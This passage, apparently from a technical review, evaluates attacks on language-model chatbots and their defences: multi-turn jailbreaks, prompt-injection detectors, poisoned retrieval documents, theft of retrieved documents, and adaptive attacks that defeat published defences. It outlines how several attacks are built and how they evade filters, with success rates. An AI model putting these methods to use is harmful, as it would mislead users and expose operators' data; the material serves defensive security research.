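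People broke through defences that had held up well against automated attacks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, paid experienced testers to draw 240 kinds of harmful content from defended versions of a Llama model. Up to three testers attempted each kind, and each tester had 30 minutes. The researchers compared the testers with six automated methods, counting an automated success if any of the six worked. The testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on the three defences where the comparison was possible.

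But more than 91% of the successful human attacks took several messages, while the automated methods were designed for a single message. The comparison doesn't show whether people write better attacks or just benefit from having more messages. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the rates. Attacker models have also improved since 2024.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, seem to show the reverse. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a platform where people try to break 30 deliberately protected chatbots and similar systems. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

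"Automated" here means that a program sent the messages, though a person may have written them. The researchers classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the comparison partly measures persistence. Users who can write such programs may also be more skilled. More than half of the automated cases also included manual sessions, and in some challenges that needed creativity, people working by hand found the answer faster.

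Persistence may explain much of both results. Li and colleagues' testers could respond to each refusal, and Crucible's users could try thousands of variations. Only 2% of messages to Crucible succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they attempted. A test that sends each attack once would have made these systems look far safer than they were.

### Wording, goal and ordinary traffic

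A detector can do worse on real attacks for at least three reasons: the attackers use different words, they want something different, or the attacks arrive among different harmless messages. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) provides evidence on all three. The study tested three published detectors (one from ProtectAI and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2), with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

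The text around an attack can hide it from a detector, even if the attack's wording and goal stay the same. ProtectAI's detector gave harmlessly worded instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 on their own, but 0.07 inside a document. The score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text and 0.60 with the same amount of meaningless padding, so the drop was not just due to length. A bare instruction is therefore a poor simulation of an attack hidden in a customer review.

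Biswas tested the effect of an attack's goal by hiding different instructions in the same kinds of document. The larger version of Prompt-Guard-2 missed 22% of the instructions that inserted scams or misinformation, but 69% of those that only changed how the model behaved, such as by making it answer in emoji. Prompt-Guard-2 seems to respond more to harmful subject matter than to the attempt to take control. Researchers who tell a model to make its attacks as harmful as possible may therefore produce attacks that are unusually easy to detect.

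The three detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks typed as prompts, but between 69% and 97% of hidden instructions that changed the model's behaviour. Attacks that are hard to detect don't always work, though. About two in five of the hidden instructions worked on two small Qwen models, and the detectors missed those about as often as the ones that failed.

The number of false alarms depends on the kind of harmless text a detector sees. ProtectAI's detector flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts used to set its threshold, but 40% of harmless documents and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. An operator who tested it only on everyday prompts would not expect so many false alarms.

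The share of attacks affects how many alarms are false, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages. In a test with 5,000 of each, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If 10,000 people visit and attacks occur at the rate Lin and colleagues found for jailbreaks, there are only 175 attacks. The detector then raises about 158 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so more than a third of the people it stops have done nothing wrong. During a raid, when a large share of visitors attack, almost every alarm would again be correct.

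Some tests combine real harmless messages with simulated attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used 770 harmless messages to chatbots run by Singapore's public service and 159 machine-generated attacks. A strength of this test is that the harmless messages include legitimate commands that look like attacks. But a detector trained on such a mixture could learn to distinguish people's typing from a model's prose. It would then do well in the test but miss attacks that people wrote in ordinary words. JPMorgan Chase's researchers reduced this risk for their off-topic filter by refining their invented questions to read more like real ones.

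### Are competitors like real attackers?

Competitions are a compromise between simulated attacks and logs of real ones, which operators seldom release. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a public game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. In an experiment lasting just over five weeks, 15,448 players sent 279,675 messages, an average of about eight per player on each level. Players must enter the password to advance, so the researchers can identify successful attacks without relying on another model to judge them. Pfister and colleagues, who work for the security company Lakera, argue that automated attacks are less varied than those from a crowd.

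Competitors are a reasonable stand-in for pranksters, because both attack for fun, use their own words and change their approach after a refusal. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with dozens of people who try to make language models fail. It describes the activity as exploring limits without malice, mostly by hand and with a lot of help from others. This sounds like a raid organised on a message board, although the 4chan users may have been more malicious.

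Competitors differ from people who attack for gain. Gandalf's players all want a password, and Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that this narrow goal limits what their results show about other chatbots. A fraudster might want a refund, a false answer or another customer's details, and would have no use for most of the players' tricks. Players also get hints about the defence on each level, whereas a company would normally keep its defences secret.

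Competitors and criminals also choose their targets differently. On Crucible, the challenge with the lowest success rate drew 55,201 attempts, more than a quarter of the total, presumably because its difficulty attracted competitors. Someone looking for free programming help or a chatbot to send phishing emails would probably give up much sooner and try another website. Competitions therefore give a better idea of what a determined person can achieve than of how long an ordinary attacker will keep trying.

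## Do simple defences stop poisoned documents?

Defences against poisoned documents have to examine the retrieved passages or change how the model uses them, because an out-of-domain detector checks only the visitor's question. Several simple defences work well against the first published attacks, but some rely on features that an attacker can remove.

### Two conditions for a planted text

To work, a planted text has to be retrieved and then sway the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

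The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no false answer, while a passage that supports the false answer may not resemble the question closely enough to rank highly. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts. They use a language model to write a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, which meets the generation condition. They automatically check that a model given only this passage repeats the answer, and generate another version if it doesn't. They then put the target question in front of the passage to meet the retrieval condition. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model can adjust the question's wording, but this increased success little or not at all.

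The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions, in knowledge bases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. The chatbot used Google's PaLM 2 model and retrieved five passages per question. It gave the attacker's answer to 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge benchmark. The rate was 99% for HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several documents, and 91% for MS-MARCO, which is based on web pages. With seven other models, the attack succeeded 88% to 98% of the time.

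A comparison on NQ shows that an attacker needs both conditions:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| A command to give the false answer, with the question in it | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The attacker in this experiment could not read the knowledge base or send the chatbot messages, but could add documents and knew which questions to target. The attacker added only five texts to a knowledge base of millions, but those five could fill all five places in the prompt. The attack's success rate fell when the chatbot retrieved more than five passages, because the rest had to be genuine.

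An attack can fail even when poisoned passages fill every place in the retrieved results. When Fasolino did this, few replies repeated the falsehood. Zou and colleagues tested each passage on a model before planting it, which may partly explain why their attack succeeded more often.

### How much correct text competes

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions. With GPT-4o mini as the chatbot's model, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the NQ questions, down from the original 97%. Zhang and colleagues think the change of model probably explains the drop.

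They then made a medium and a large version of each knowledge base by adding more texts containing the correct answers in varied wording. The table shows the results on NQ for PoisonedRAG and a version of CorruptRAG, an attack designed to make each planted text as effective as possible.

| Knowledge base | PoisonedRAG success | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG success |
|---|---|---|---|
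| Original | 62% | 27% | 88% |
| Medium expansion | 11% | 65% | 50% |
| Large expansion | 3% | 89% | 20% |

In the original knowledge base, the search found only one correct text for most questions, so the planted texts had little competition. The added texts pushed many of the planted ones out of the top five results and gave the model better evidence against those that remained.

An operator could use this as a defence by covering important facts in several documents. However, the added texts were all close in meaning to the questions under attack, so an operator who doesn't know which questions an attacker will choose would have to write extra documents for every possible target. The original knowledge base may also be more like a small website's, where a fact such as the clinic's minimum gap between doses might appear in only one document.

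Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, tested a much weaker attacker, who could place only one text among ten retrieved passages. With no defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded between 5.2% and 30.0% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. They argue that an attacker who relies on web search will rarely control most of the results. That is reasonable for a well-covered subject, but less so for one that few people have written about.

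The attacks were also less effective in longer conversations. Zhang and colleagues tested a chatbot that rewrote each question to include context from earlier messages, and the rewritten questions matched the planted texts less closely. Chatbots that search only when the model needs information were less exposed too.

### Telling the model to check its sources

The simplest defence is to add a sentence to the operator's instructions. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) report that instructions already in common use cut the average success rate of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. They tested five attacks on DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Max. The table averages the 15 combinations of attack and model in their main results, and shows a slightly smaller drop than the headline figures.

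| Extra instruction | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Keep the answer short | 76.7% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 43.1% |
| Check the passages for false information | 39.2% |
| Check the passages and use real-world knowledge | 26.7% |

The comparison starts with an instruction to be brief, which helps the attacker because it leaves the model little room to point out a contradiction. Some of the drop may therefore come from removing that instruction. However, adding a second check to the first made a clear difference.

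Dahal and Xiong (2026) found the opposite effect in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They told Llama 3 8B, a small model, to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted text per question, this warning raised the share of replies endorsing the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on NQ. The model may have lacked the information to identify the false passage, or a general warning may work less well than an instruction to compare the passages with known facts. Neither study tested the other's wording on its own models, so an operator can't assume that such an instruction will help.

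These instructions also depend on what the model already knows. A model can reject a false claim about who runs a famous company, but it has no independent knowledge of when the Mill Street clinic opens. Telling the model to use real-world knowledge conflicts with telling it to decline when the documents lack the answer, so an operator who does so to resist poisoning may get more unsupported answers to out-of-domain questions.

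Dai and colleagues then built an attack that overcomes the checking instructions. The attacker plants false passages along with an instruction telling the language model not to doubt them. This instruction is barely related to the visitor's question, so a normal search would not retrieve it. The attacker therefore alters the embedding model so that the search returns the instruction for the target question, then publishes the altered model online, hoping an operator will use it.

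This attack succeeded 94% of the time on NQ with GPT-4o mini, compared with 48% for the best earlier attack under the same defensive instructions. On other questions, the altered embedding model lost at most 1.13 percentage points on the measures reported for three benchmarks, so an ordinary quality test would probably not reveal the change.

DisarmRAG's attacker tampers with the search as well as planting documents, so the result does not show that the instructions are useless against someone who can only plant documents. Downloading the embedding model from its original developer, rather than a modified copy from an unknown person, would prevent this tampering unless the developer's own copy had been altered.

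### Looking for unnatural text

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds surprising. The model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, and the filter combines the probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | earlier words))

Here N is the number of words, or more precisely the number of word fragments the model uses. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. If an attacker replaces the last word with one whose probability is 1/2,048, the perplexity rises to 16.

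The perplexity filter is meant to catch attacks in which a program chooses words to raise a text's position in the search results, even if the text makes little sense. Dai and colleagues measured a perplexity of 35 for normal text and between 153 and 2,818 for texts from three such programs. Texts from the simpler version of PoisonedRAG contain only an ordinary question and a fluent passage written by a language model, and a false passage can be as easy to predict, word by word, as a true one.

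Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold strict enough to catch most of their planted texts also removed a large share of the genuine ones. Their description of the test is puzzling, because they name cl100k_base as the model that calculated perplexity. It is a tokeniser, which splits text into fragments and does not assign the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. But Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they tested a perplexity filter, which reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%.

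*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, by contrast, reports that even a trivial perplexity filter can distinguish the texts used in earlier attacks from harmless ones with an AUC of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. The studies may have used different attacks, language models or harmless texts.

Even a filter with a high AUC can be impractical for a large knowledge base. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the 2.7 million texts in the NQ collection would remove about 27,000 genuine texts. Screening only the retrieved passages would avoid most of that loss, but a wrongly flagged passage might be the only one with the answer.

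### Rewording the question

Many planted texts contain the question they target. An operator can therefore have a language model reword each visitor's question before the search, so that the planted text may no longer be the closest match.

In Zou and colleagues' test, rewording the question reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 87% on NQ, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Zhang and colleagues found no reduction on NQ. The search matches texts by meaning, so a reworded question that still finds genuine passages will usually find planted ones too.

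This also weakens one objection to PoisonedRAG, that no attacker could know a visitor's exact question in advance. DirtyRAG argues that earlier attacks would therefore require watching conversations as they happen. But if a text planted for one wording still works for most others, the attacker only needs to guess what people will ask, which is easy for a question like "How long should I wait between doses?" on a vaccination website.

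Zhang and colleagues also tested defences that change how the model uses its passages. InstructRAG has the model reason about which passages to trust. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage and combines the answers using the keywords they share. TrustRAG groups the passages by their embeddings, discards suspiciously tight groups and has the model compare the rest with its own knowledge. The table gives attack success rates on NQ. The last column covers an attack that plants commands to make the chatbot refuse to answer.

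| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 85% |
| Reworded question | 62% | 83% | 88% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 85% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 7% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% |

InstructRAG resisted planted commands far better than planted false statements. A model can detect that an order to refuse doesn't belong in a reference document, but a false statement looks like the information the model is supposed to use. RobustRAG cut the success of both false-answer attacks by at least half, even though its design assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are malicious.

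### Following the model's attention

When a language model generates a word, it gives each part of the prompt a number, called an attention weight, that affects how much that part contributes to the result. Choudhary and colleagues reason that if one planted passage overrides nine genuine ones, it must have an unusually large influence on the reply. They use attention as a rough measure of that influence but acknowledge that it does not prove what caused an answer.

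Their filter adds up the attention that the reply gives to each passage and converts the totals into percentages:

share of passage t = 100 × attention to t / total attention to all passages

The filter then calculates the variance of the passages' shares of attention, which is the average squared distance of the shares from their mean. If the chatbot retrieves ten passages and each gets 10% of the attention, the variance is 0. If one gets 40% and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is 100. The researchers set the limit at 26.2, based on searches with no planted text. If the variance is above the limit, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the operator expects an attacker to have planted.

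When one of ten passages was planted, the version of the filter that counts attention to every word cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 5.2–30.0% to 1.6–12.6%. It reduced the success of planted commands even more. Their highest success rate without a defence was 88.2%, against a Llama 2 model answering questions about recent news, and the filter cut this to 5.0%. Accuracy on questions with no planted text fell by 4% to 6% on average. The filter also works with a closed model such as GPT-4o, because a smaller open model can process the same passages and supply the attention weights.

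But if most of the passages are planted, their influence no longer looks unusual. If six planted passages each get 12% of the attention and four genuine ones each get 7%, the variance is only 6, and the filter removes nothing.

The filter also assumes that at least two genuine passages contain the correct answer. In the clinic example, only passage A gives the minimum gap between doses. When a visitor asks about that gap, passage A would attract most of the attention, and the filter might remove it as suspicious. The method therefore suits a chatbot that searches a large collection of overlapping documents better than one with a short, carefully edited knowledge base.

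Choudhary and colleagues also optimised planted texts to spread the attention more evenly. These texts succeeded up to 35% of the time, but producing them took up to 10,000 seconds per question and required access to the model and the exact genuine passages.

### Planted texts without the question

An even simpler filter checks whether a retrieved document contains something very close to the visitor's question, which genuine documents rarely do. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that this cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and two other attacks to below 12% on every model and set of questions tested. An attacker can get round simple word matching by planting a paraphrase of the question, but when the researchers used a language model to look for paraphrases, PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA was only 8.2%.

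The CamoDocs attack leaves the target question out of its planted documents. Each document combines a harmless fragment on the subject with a fragment that supports the false answer. A program changes words in the harmless fragment so that the documents' embeddings spread out and do not form the tight cluster that TrustRAG checks for. A second step favours changes that keep the text readable.

CamoDocs succeeded more than 75% of the time against two simple filters, but only on HotpotQA. The table gives the range across three open models. Isolation Forest, a statistical method, flags embeddings that are easy to separate from the rest. The second column comes from an earlier experiment in which Zou and colleagues planted false passages without the question.

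| Questions | Share of retrieved passages that were planted, without the question in them | CamoDocs against question matching | CamoDocs against Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 99% | 75–78% | 76% |
| NQ | 48% | 39–40% | 41–44% |
| MS-MARCO | 36% | 26–28% | 23–25% |

The likely explanation is that leaving out the question makes a planted text harder to retrieve, except where any passage on the right subject ranks highly. When Jung and colleagues put the question back into their documents, the attack's success rate on NQ rose to 71–74% against Isolation Forest but fell to 6–7% against question matching. Question matching is therefore useful even though an attacker can evade it, because evading it can weaken the attack. How much it does so depends on the questions people ask and how many genuine documents compete with the planted ones.

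Newer commercial models were not much safer on HotpotQA. CamoDocs succeeded against question matching 75.5% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 72.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The attacker planted ten documents per question in these tests, twice as many as in the original PoisonedRAG experiment.

CamoDocs produces documents that read unnaturally. Its readability step nearly halved their average perplexity, but only to about 400, and the researchers' example still contains nonsensical phrases. Dai and colleagues report a perplexity of 35 for normal text, but they may have used a different language model, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Even so, a perplexity filter might work better against CamoDocs than against the plainer PoisonedRAG, because removing one sign of poisoning can introduce another.

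DirtyRAG aims to evade both question matching and perplexity filters. A language model writes the planted texts without knowing the visitors' questions, and the attacker can prompt it to support any chosen message. The paper describes the attack as robust against standard defences. If that holds up, neither of these two defences would be enough.

### The cost of discarding evidence

TrustRAG was the strongest defence against CamoDocs, reducing the attack's success rate on HotpotQA to between 23% and 29% for the three open models. But a defence that discards passages can also discard the answer. Jung and colleagues measured this loss without any poisoned documents, using Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA and on NeoQA, a benchmark about fictional events that no model could know from training.

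| Questions | Accuracy with all passages | Accuracy with TrustRAG | Accuracy with no passages | Passages that TrustRAG removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.1% | 43.7% | 37.2% | 12.8% |
| NeoQA | 29.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 91.5% |

On HotpotQA, the model could answer more than a third of the questions from memory, which hid much of the damage. On NeoQA, the chatbot with TrustRAG was hardly better than one with no documents. Its accuracy stayed below 13% at every TrustRAG threshold the researchers tried.

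The questions people ask an organisation's chatbot are more like those in NeoQA, because they are about local prices, policies and opening hours that a model is unlikely to know. The evidence for source-checking instructions has the same problem, since it also comes from questions that models can often answer from memory. Tests on public trivia probably make any defence that relies on the model's own knowledge look more effective than it is.

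### What attack success rate hides

Most poisoning studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears in the reply, even if the reply says, "One source gives this answer, but the others contradict it." Dahal and Xiong distinguish between mentioning a false answer and endorsing it, which reverses some of their results.

Researchers tested adapted versions of several defences on Llama 3 8B, with one planted text for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. TrustRAG reduced the number of replies that endorsed the false answer from 35 to 11, as judged by GPT-4o mini. Counting every reply that mentioned the false answer would have hidden this effect, because there were 60 both with TrustRAG and without a defence. On NQ, slightly more replies mentioned the false answer with TrustRAG than with a version of RobustRAG (46 against 42), but far fewer endorsed it (7 against 20).

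The unchanged total of 60 also concealed a lot of movement. TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong write the net reduction as

N = P − J

where P is the share of questions on which the defence prevents the false answer, and J is the share on which it introduces one. Here N is 20 − 20, or 0. When they checked the 40 changed replies by hand, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the chatbot had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. The defence had made the chatbot more open about the conflict in its sources, and the usual measure treated this as failure.

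Counting the replies that mention the attacker's answer also requires a baseline. For 17 of the 100 HotpotQA questions, the reply contained that answer before anyone had planted a text. With one planted text, 60 replies contained it, but only 46 of those had not contained it before. A study that reported only the rate under attack would attribute all 60 to the attacker.

Correcting for this by subtracting the rate without an attack from the rate under attack can also mislead researchers. If a defence leaves the rate under attack unchanged but makes the false answer appear more often when there is no attack, the gap between the two rates shrinks, which looks like an improvement. This happened with TrustRAG on HotpotQA, where the gap narrowed by 12 percentage points entirely because the false answer was mentioned more often with the unpoisoned knowledge base. Dahal and Xiong therefore recommend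 reporting all four rates, with and without the attack and with and without the defence.

Results for attacks that aim to make the chatbot refuse need the same care. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an attack called Phantom never succeeded on NQ without a defence, but its success rate was 30% when the chatbot reworded questions as a defence. The rewording itself had probably made the chatbot refuse, and the test had no way to distinguish those refusals from ones caused by the attack.

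Dai and colleagues use a stricter definition of success, under which the reply must contain the false answer and not the correct one. This excludes replies that correct the falsehood, but still counts those that reject it without giving the right answer. When Zou and colleagues checked their results by hand, they got similar figures to those from counting every reply that mentioned the false answer. For PaLM 2 on NQ, counting mentions gave 97% and the hand check gave 98%. But their planted texts usually filled all five places in the retrieved results, so the model rarely had conflicting evidence to discuss. Counting mentions seems to become unreliable when the model sees evidence on both sides, as it will with most defences that work.

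Endorsement is also hard to judge. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 64 of the 69 replies where it gave a definite verdict, but it was uncertain about another 26. It also could not decide whether 147 of 200 TrustRAG replies to ordinary HotpotQA questions were correct. TrustRAG may have protected users mainly by giving vague answers, and Dahal and Xiong leave open whether the replies were still useful.

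### Which defences need a clumsy attacker?

Some filters work only if the attacker makes an avoidable mistake. Removing duplicates helps only if the attacker plants the same text more than once, and Zou and colleagues found that it had no effect on PoisonedRAG, whose texts all differ. A perplexity filter can catch a poisoned text only if its wording is unnatural. Question matching can catch one only if it contains a copy or paraphrase of the question, although leaving that out can make the text harder to retrieve.

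Other filters work only when few of the attacker's texts appear in the search results. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the search scores, such as one passage scoring far above the rest. With one planted text per HotpotQA question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 replies that contained the false answer. With five, neither caught any of the 96 such replies, because the planted texts all scored highly and none stood out. The attacker only had to add reworded copies of the same text. Attention filters have the same weakness, as does any method that relies on the majority of passages.

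The defences that depend least on the attacker writing clumsily make it harder to plant a text or to supply most of the evidence. The operator of a small website can stop outsiders from planting even well-written text by approving each document and keeping customers' reviews out of the knowledge base. If a chatbot must use outsiders' text, it can retrieve several independent, reliable documents on each subject, so that the attacker's text makes up less of the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this worked better against PoisonedRAG than rewording questions or filtering by perplexity, although CorruptRAG still succeeded on one question in five in the largest NQ knowledge base.

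## Do defences that pass a fixed test survive attackers who adapt?

Defences that pass a fixed test often fail against attackers who adapt. A fixed test sends a defence the same list of attacks every time, so a good score shows only that the defence stops those attacks. An attacker who is refused can change the attack and try again. Several defences that let through almost no attacks in a fixed test have let through more than 90% of attacks built to beat them.

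### Stealing a chatbot's documents

An operator may want a chatbot to use documents such as licensed text or internal reports without giving users copies of them. To steal these documents, an attacker asks questions that retrieve many different passages and adds an instruction that makes the model copy them into its replies.

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to repeat the retrieved text. *MARAGE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B with two attacks. One was a hand-written request to repeat the text. The other was a string of characters that a program had optimised on 50 sample passages, using the model's internal calculations to make copying more likely. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the whole passage, word for word.

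| Attack | No defence | Model told not to repeat the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| Optimised | 79.6% | 78.8% |

An operator who tested only the hand-written attack would conclude that the instruction prevents five thefts in six, but against the optimised attack it prevented only about one in a hundred. The researchers appear to have reused a string optimised without the instruction in place, which would mean that the stronger attack got past the instruction without being adapted to it.

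The defence results cover one small model and one collection of web text. The attacker also needed a copy of the model, though this may matter less than it seems. When the researchers optimised strings on three models together and tried them on six others, with no defence in place, they extracted between 62.5% and 100% of a set of biomedical passages.

The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison between models. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six published theft attacks on chatbots with no defence. They measured leakage as the number of different passages stolen, divided by the most that 200 questions could have retrieved. With a knowledge base of company emails, an attack called RAG-Thief extracted 3.3% from GPT-5.1 and 64.4% from DeepSeek V3. Another, PoR, extracted 83.2% from GPT-5.1 and 6.8% from DeepSeek V3. A tester who ran only one of these attacks would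 have judged one of the models fairly safe, even though the other attack extracted more than 60% from it.

The researchers found that leakage is roughly the product of two numbers:

leakage ≈ T × C

T is the share of questions that make the model copy retrieved text. C is the number of different passages the questions retrieve, as a share of the maximum. For one attack on GPT-5.1, T was 0.845 and C was 0.870. The predicted leakage was their product, 0.735, and the measured leakage was 0.695.

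The formula helps explain what happened when the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini judge the intent of each message and block suspicious ones. Most of the attacks openly ordered the chatbot to repeat its text, so this filter caught them easily. The researchers then reworded the order, which affects T, and kept each attack's way of choosing questions, which affects C. They also tested an output check, which blocks a reply that overlaps too much with the retrieved passages. The table gives leakage from a chatbot that used DeepSeek V3 and a collection of financial texts.

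| Attack | No defence | Input filter | Input filter, reworded attack | Input filter and output check, reworded attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 7.3% | 0.6% | 59.0% | 25.9% |
| GEN-PIDE | 57.5% | 0.2% | 59.6% | 26.5% |
| PoR | 48.7% | 0.2% | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| DGEA | 7.5% | 0.8% | 12.6% | 5.0% |
| IKEA | 13.6% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 30.0% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 2.0% | 23.1% | 9.0% |

The filter cut the leak rate of every original attack to 2% or less, and rewording the attacks undid most or all of that reduction. Rewording brought GEN-PIDE back to 59.6%, about the same as the 57.5% it leaked without a defence. The paper's text gives GEN-PIDE's undefended rate as 7.3%, but in the table that rate belongs to TGTB. The reworded versions of TGTB and IKEA were far stronger than the originals had been without a defence.

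The output check removed about half or more of the remaining leakage. It examines the chatbot's answers, so rewording the question does not automatically defeat it. But the researchers designed the new wording to get past the input filter, and an attacker who also targeted the output check might do better.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection could withstand attackers who adapt. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work, such as automated search, and checked the successes by hand.

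| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt so the model can tell trusted text from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised safety instruction | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Every case tested |
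| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the defences can't be ranked by these figures.

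The study shows that these defences can fail, but it is a poor guide to how often they would fail in use. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and they gave their search program the detectors' confidence scores, which a visitor to a website would not normally see. Giving an attacker these advantages is a reasonable way to test whether a defence can be broken.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. Together, they broke every scenario in a subset, while the search program broke 69% of them. This compares the combined results of a crowd with those of one program, so it does not show that a typical person is the better attacker.

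### A competition that counted the attempts

The LLMail-Inject competition gives a better idea of how much work an attack takes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant that answered questions using a user's emails. Competitors wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. To succeed, an email had to be among those the assistant read, avoid detection and trigger the right action with the right details.

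Competitors knew which defences they faced and learned which steps each attempt had passed, but could not see the assistant's replies. In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 621 people made 370,724 submissions. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April, in which another 218 people made 90,916 submissions. Of the 461,640 submissions across both phases, 208,095 were distinct.

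Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded, but that percentage counts failed early drafts as well as finished attacks. The organisers therefore also calculated the share of teams that eventually beat each defence and how many attempts those teams needed. The table's first results column covers the most complex of the four tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. In that task, the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email. The second column averages all four tasks. The last two columns come from later tests on every email that had triggered the unwanted action, whether or not a defence had caught it.

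| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before first success | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker, which reads a model's internal activity | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| All together | 16.6% | – | – | – |

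The judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that tried the most complex task got past it. This is possible because a team can make hundreds of attempts and needs only one to succeed. Teams also varied widely around the averages. Some got through quickly, while a few needed thousands of attempts.

The updated text classifier caught 67.8% of the first-phase attacks but only 48.7% of the second-phase ones. The organisers had blocked close copies of the earlier attacks, so competitors had to invent others, which were harder for the classifier to recognise. Testing it only on the attacks seen by February would have overstated how well it worked in April. TaskTracker caught a larger share of the later attacks than of the earlier ones, so adaptation does not weaken every defence equally.

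Combining the defences helped most. The share of teams that beat all four was 16.6%. It would have been about 4% (0.600 × 0.529 × 0.440 × 0.318) if a team's chance of beating one defence were independent of its chance of beating the others. The actual share was probably higher because skilled teams could beat several. In the second phase, no submission beat the full combination when GPT-4o mini was the assistant.

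Nasr and colleagues, however, got past every combination of detectors they tried and concluded that adding more does not solve the problem. Their result may differ because three of the four detectors they tested were small text classifiers of the same basic type, so one attack could exploit a weakness they shared. The LLMail-Inject organisers combined methods that work in different ways. Their competitors also had less feedback and only one main goal, getting the assistant to send an email. Even so, five weeks without a successful attack does not prove that one is impossible.

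Each detector also raises false alarms. The organisers set theirs to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails, but three such detectors could together flag almost 15% if each flagged different ones.

### A perfect score has two explanations

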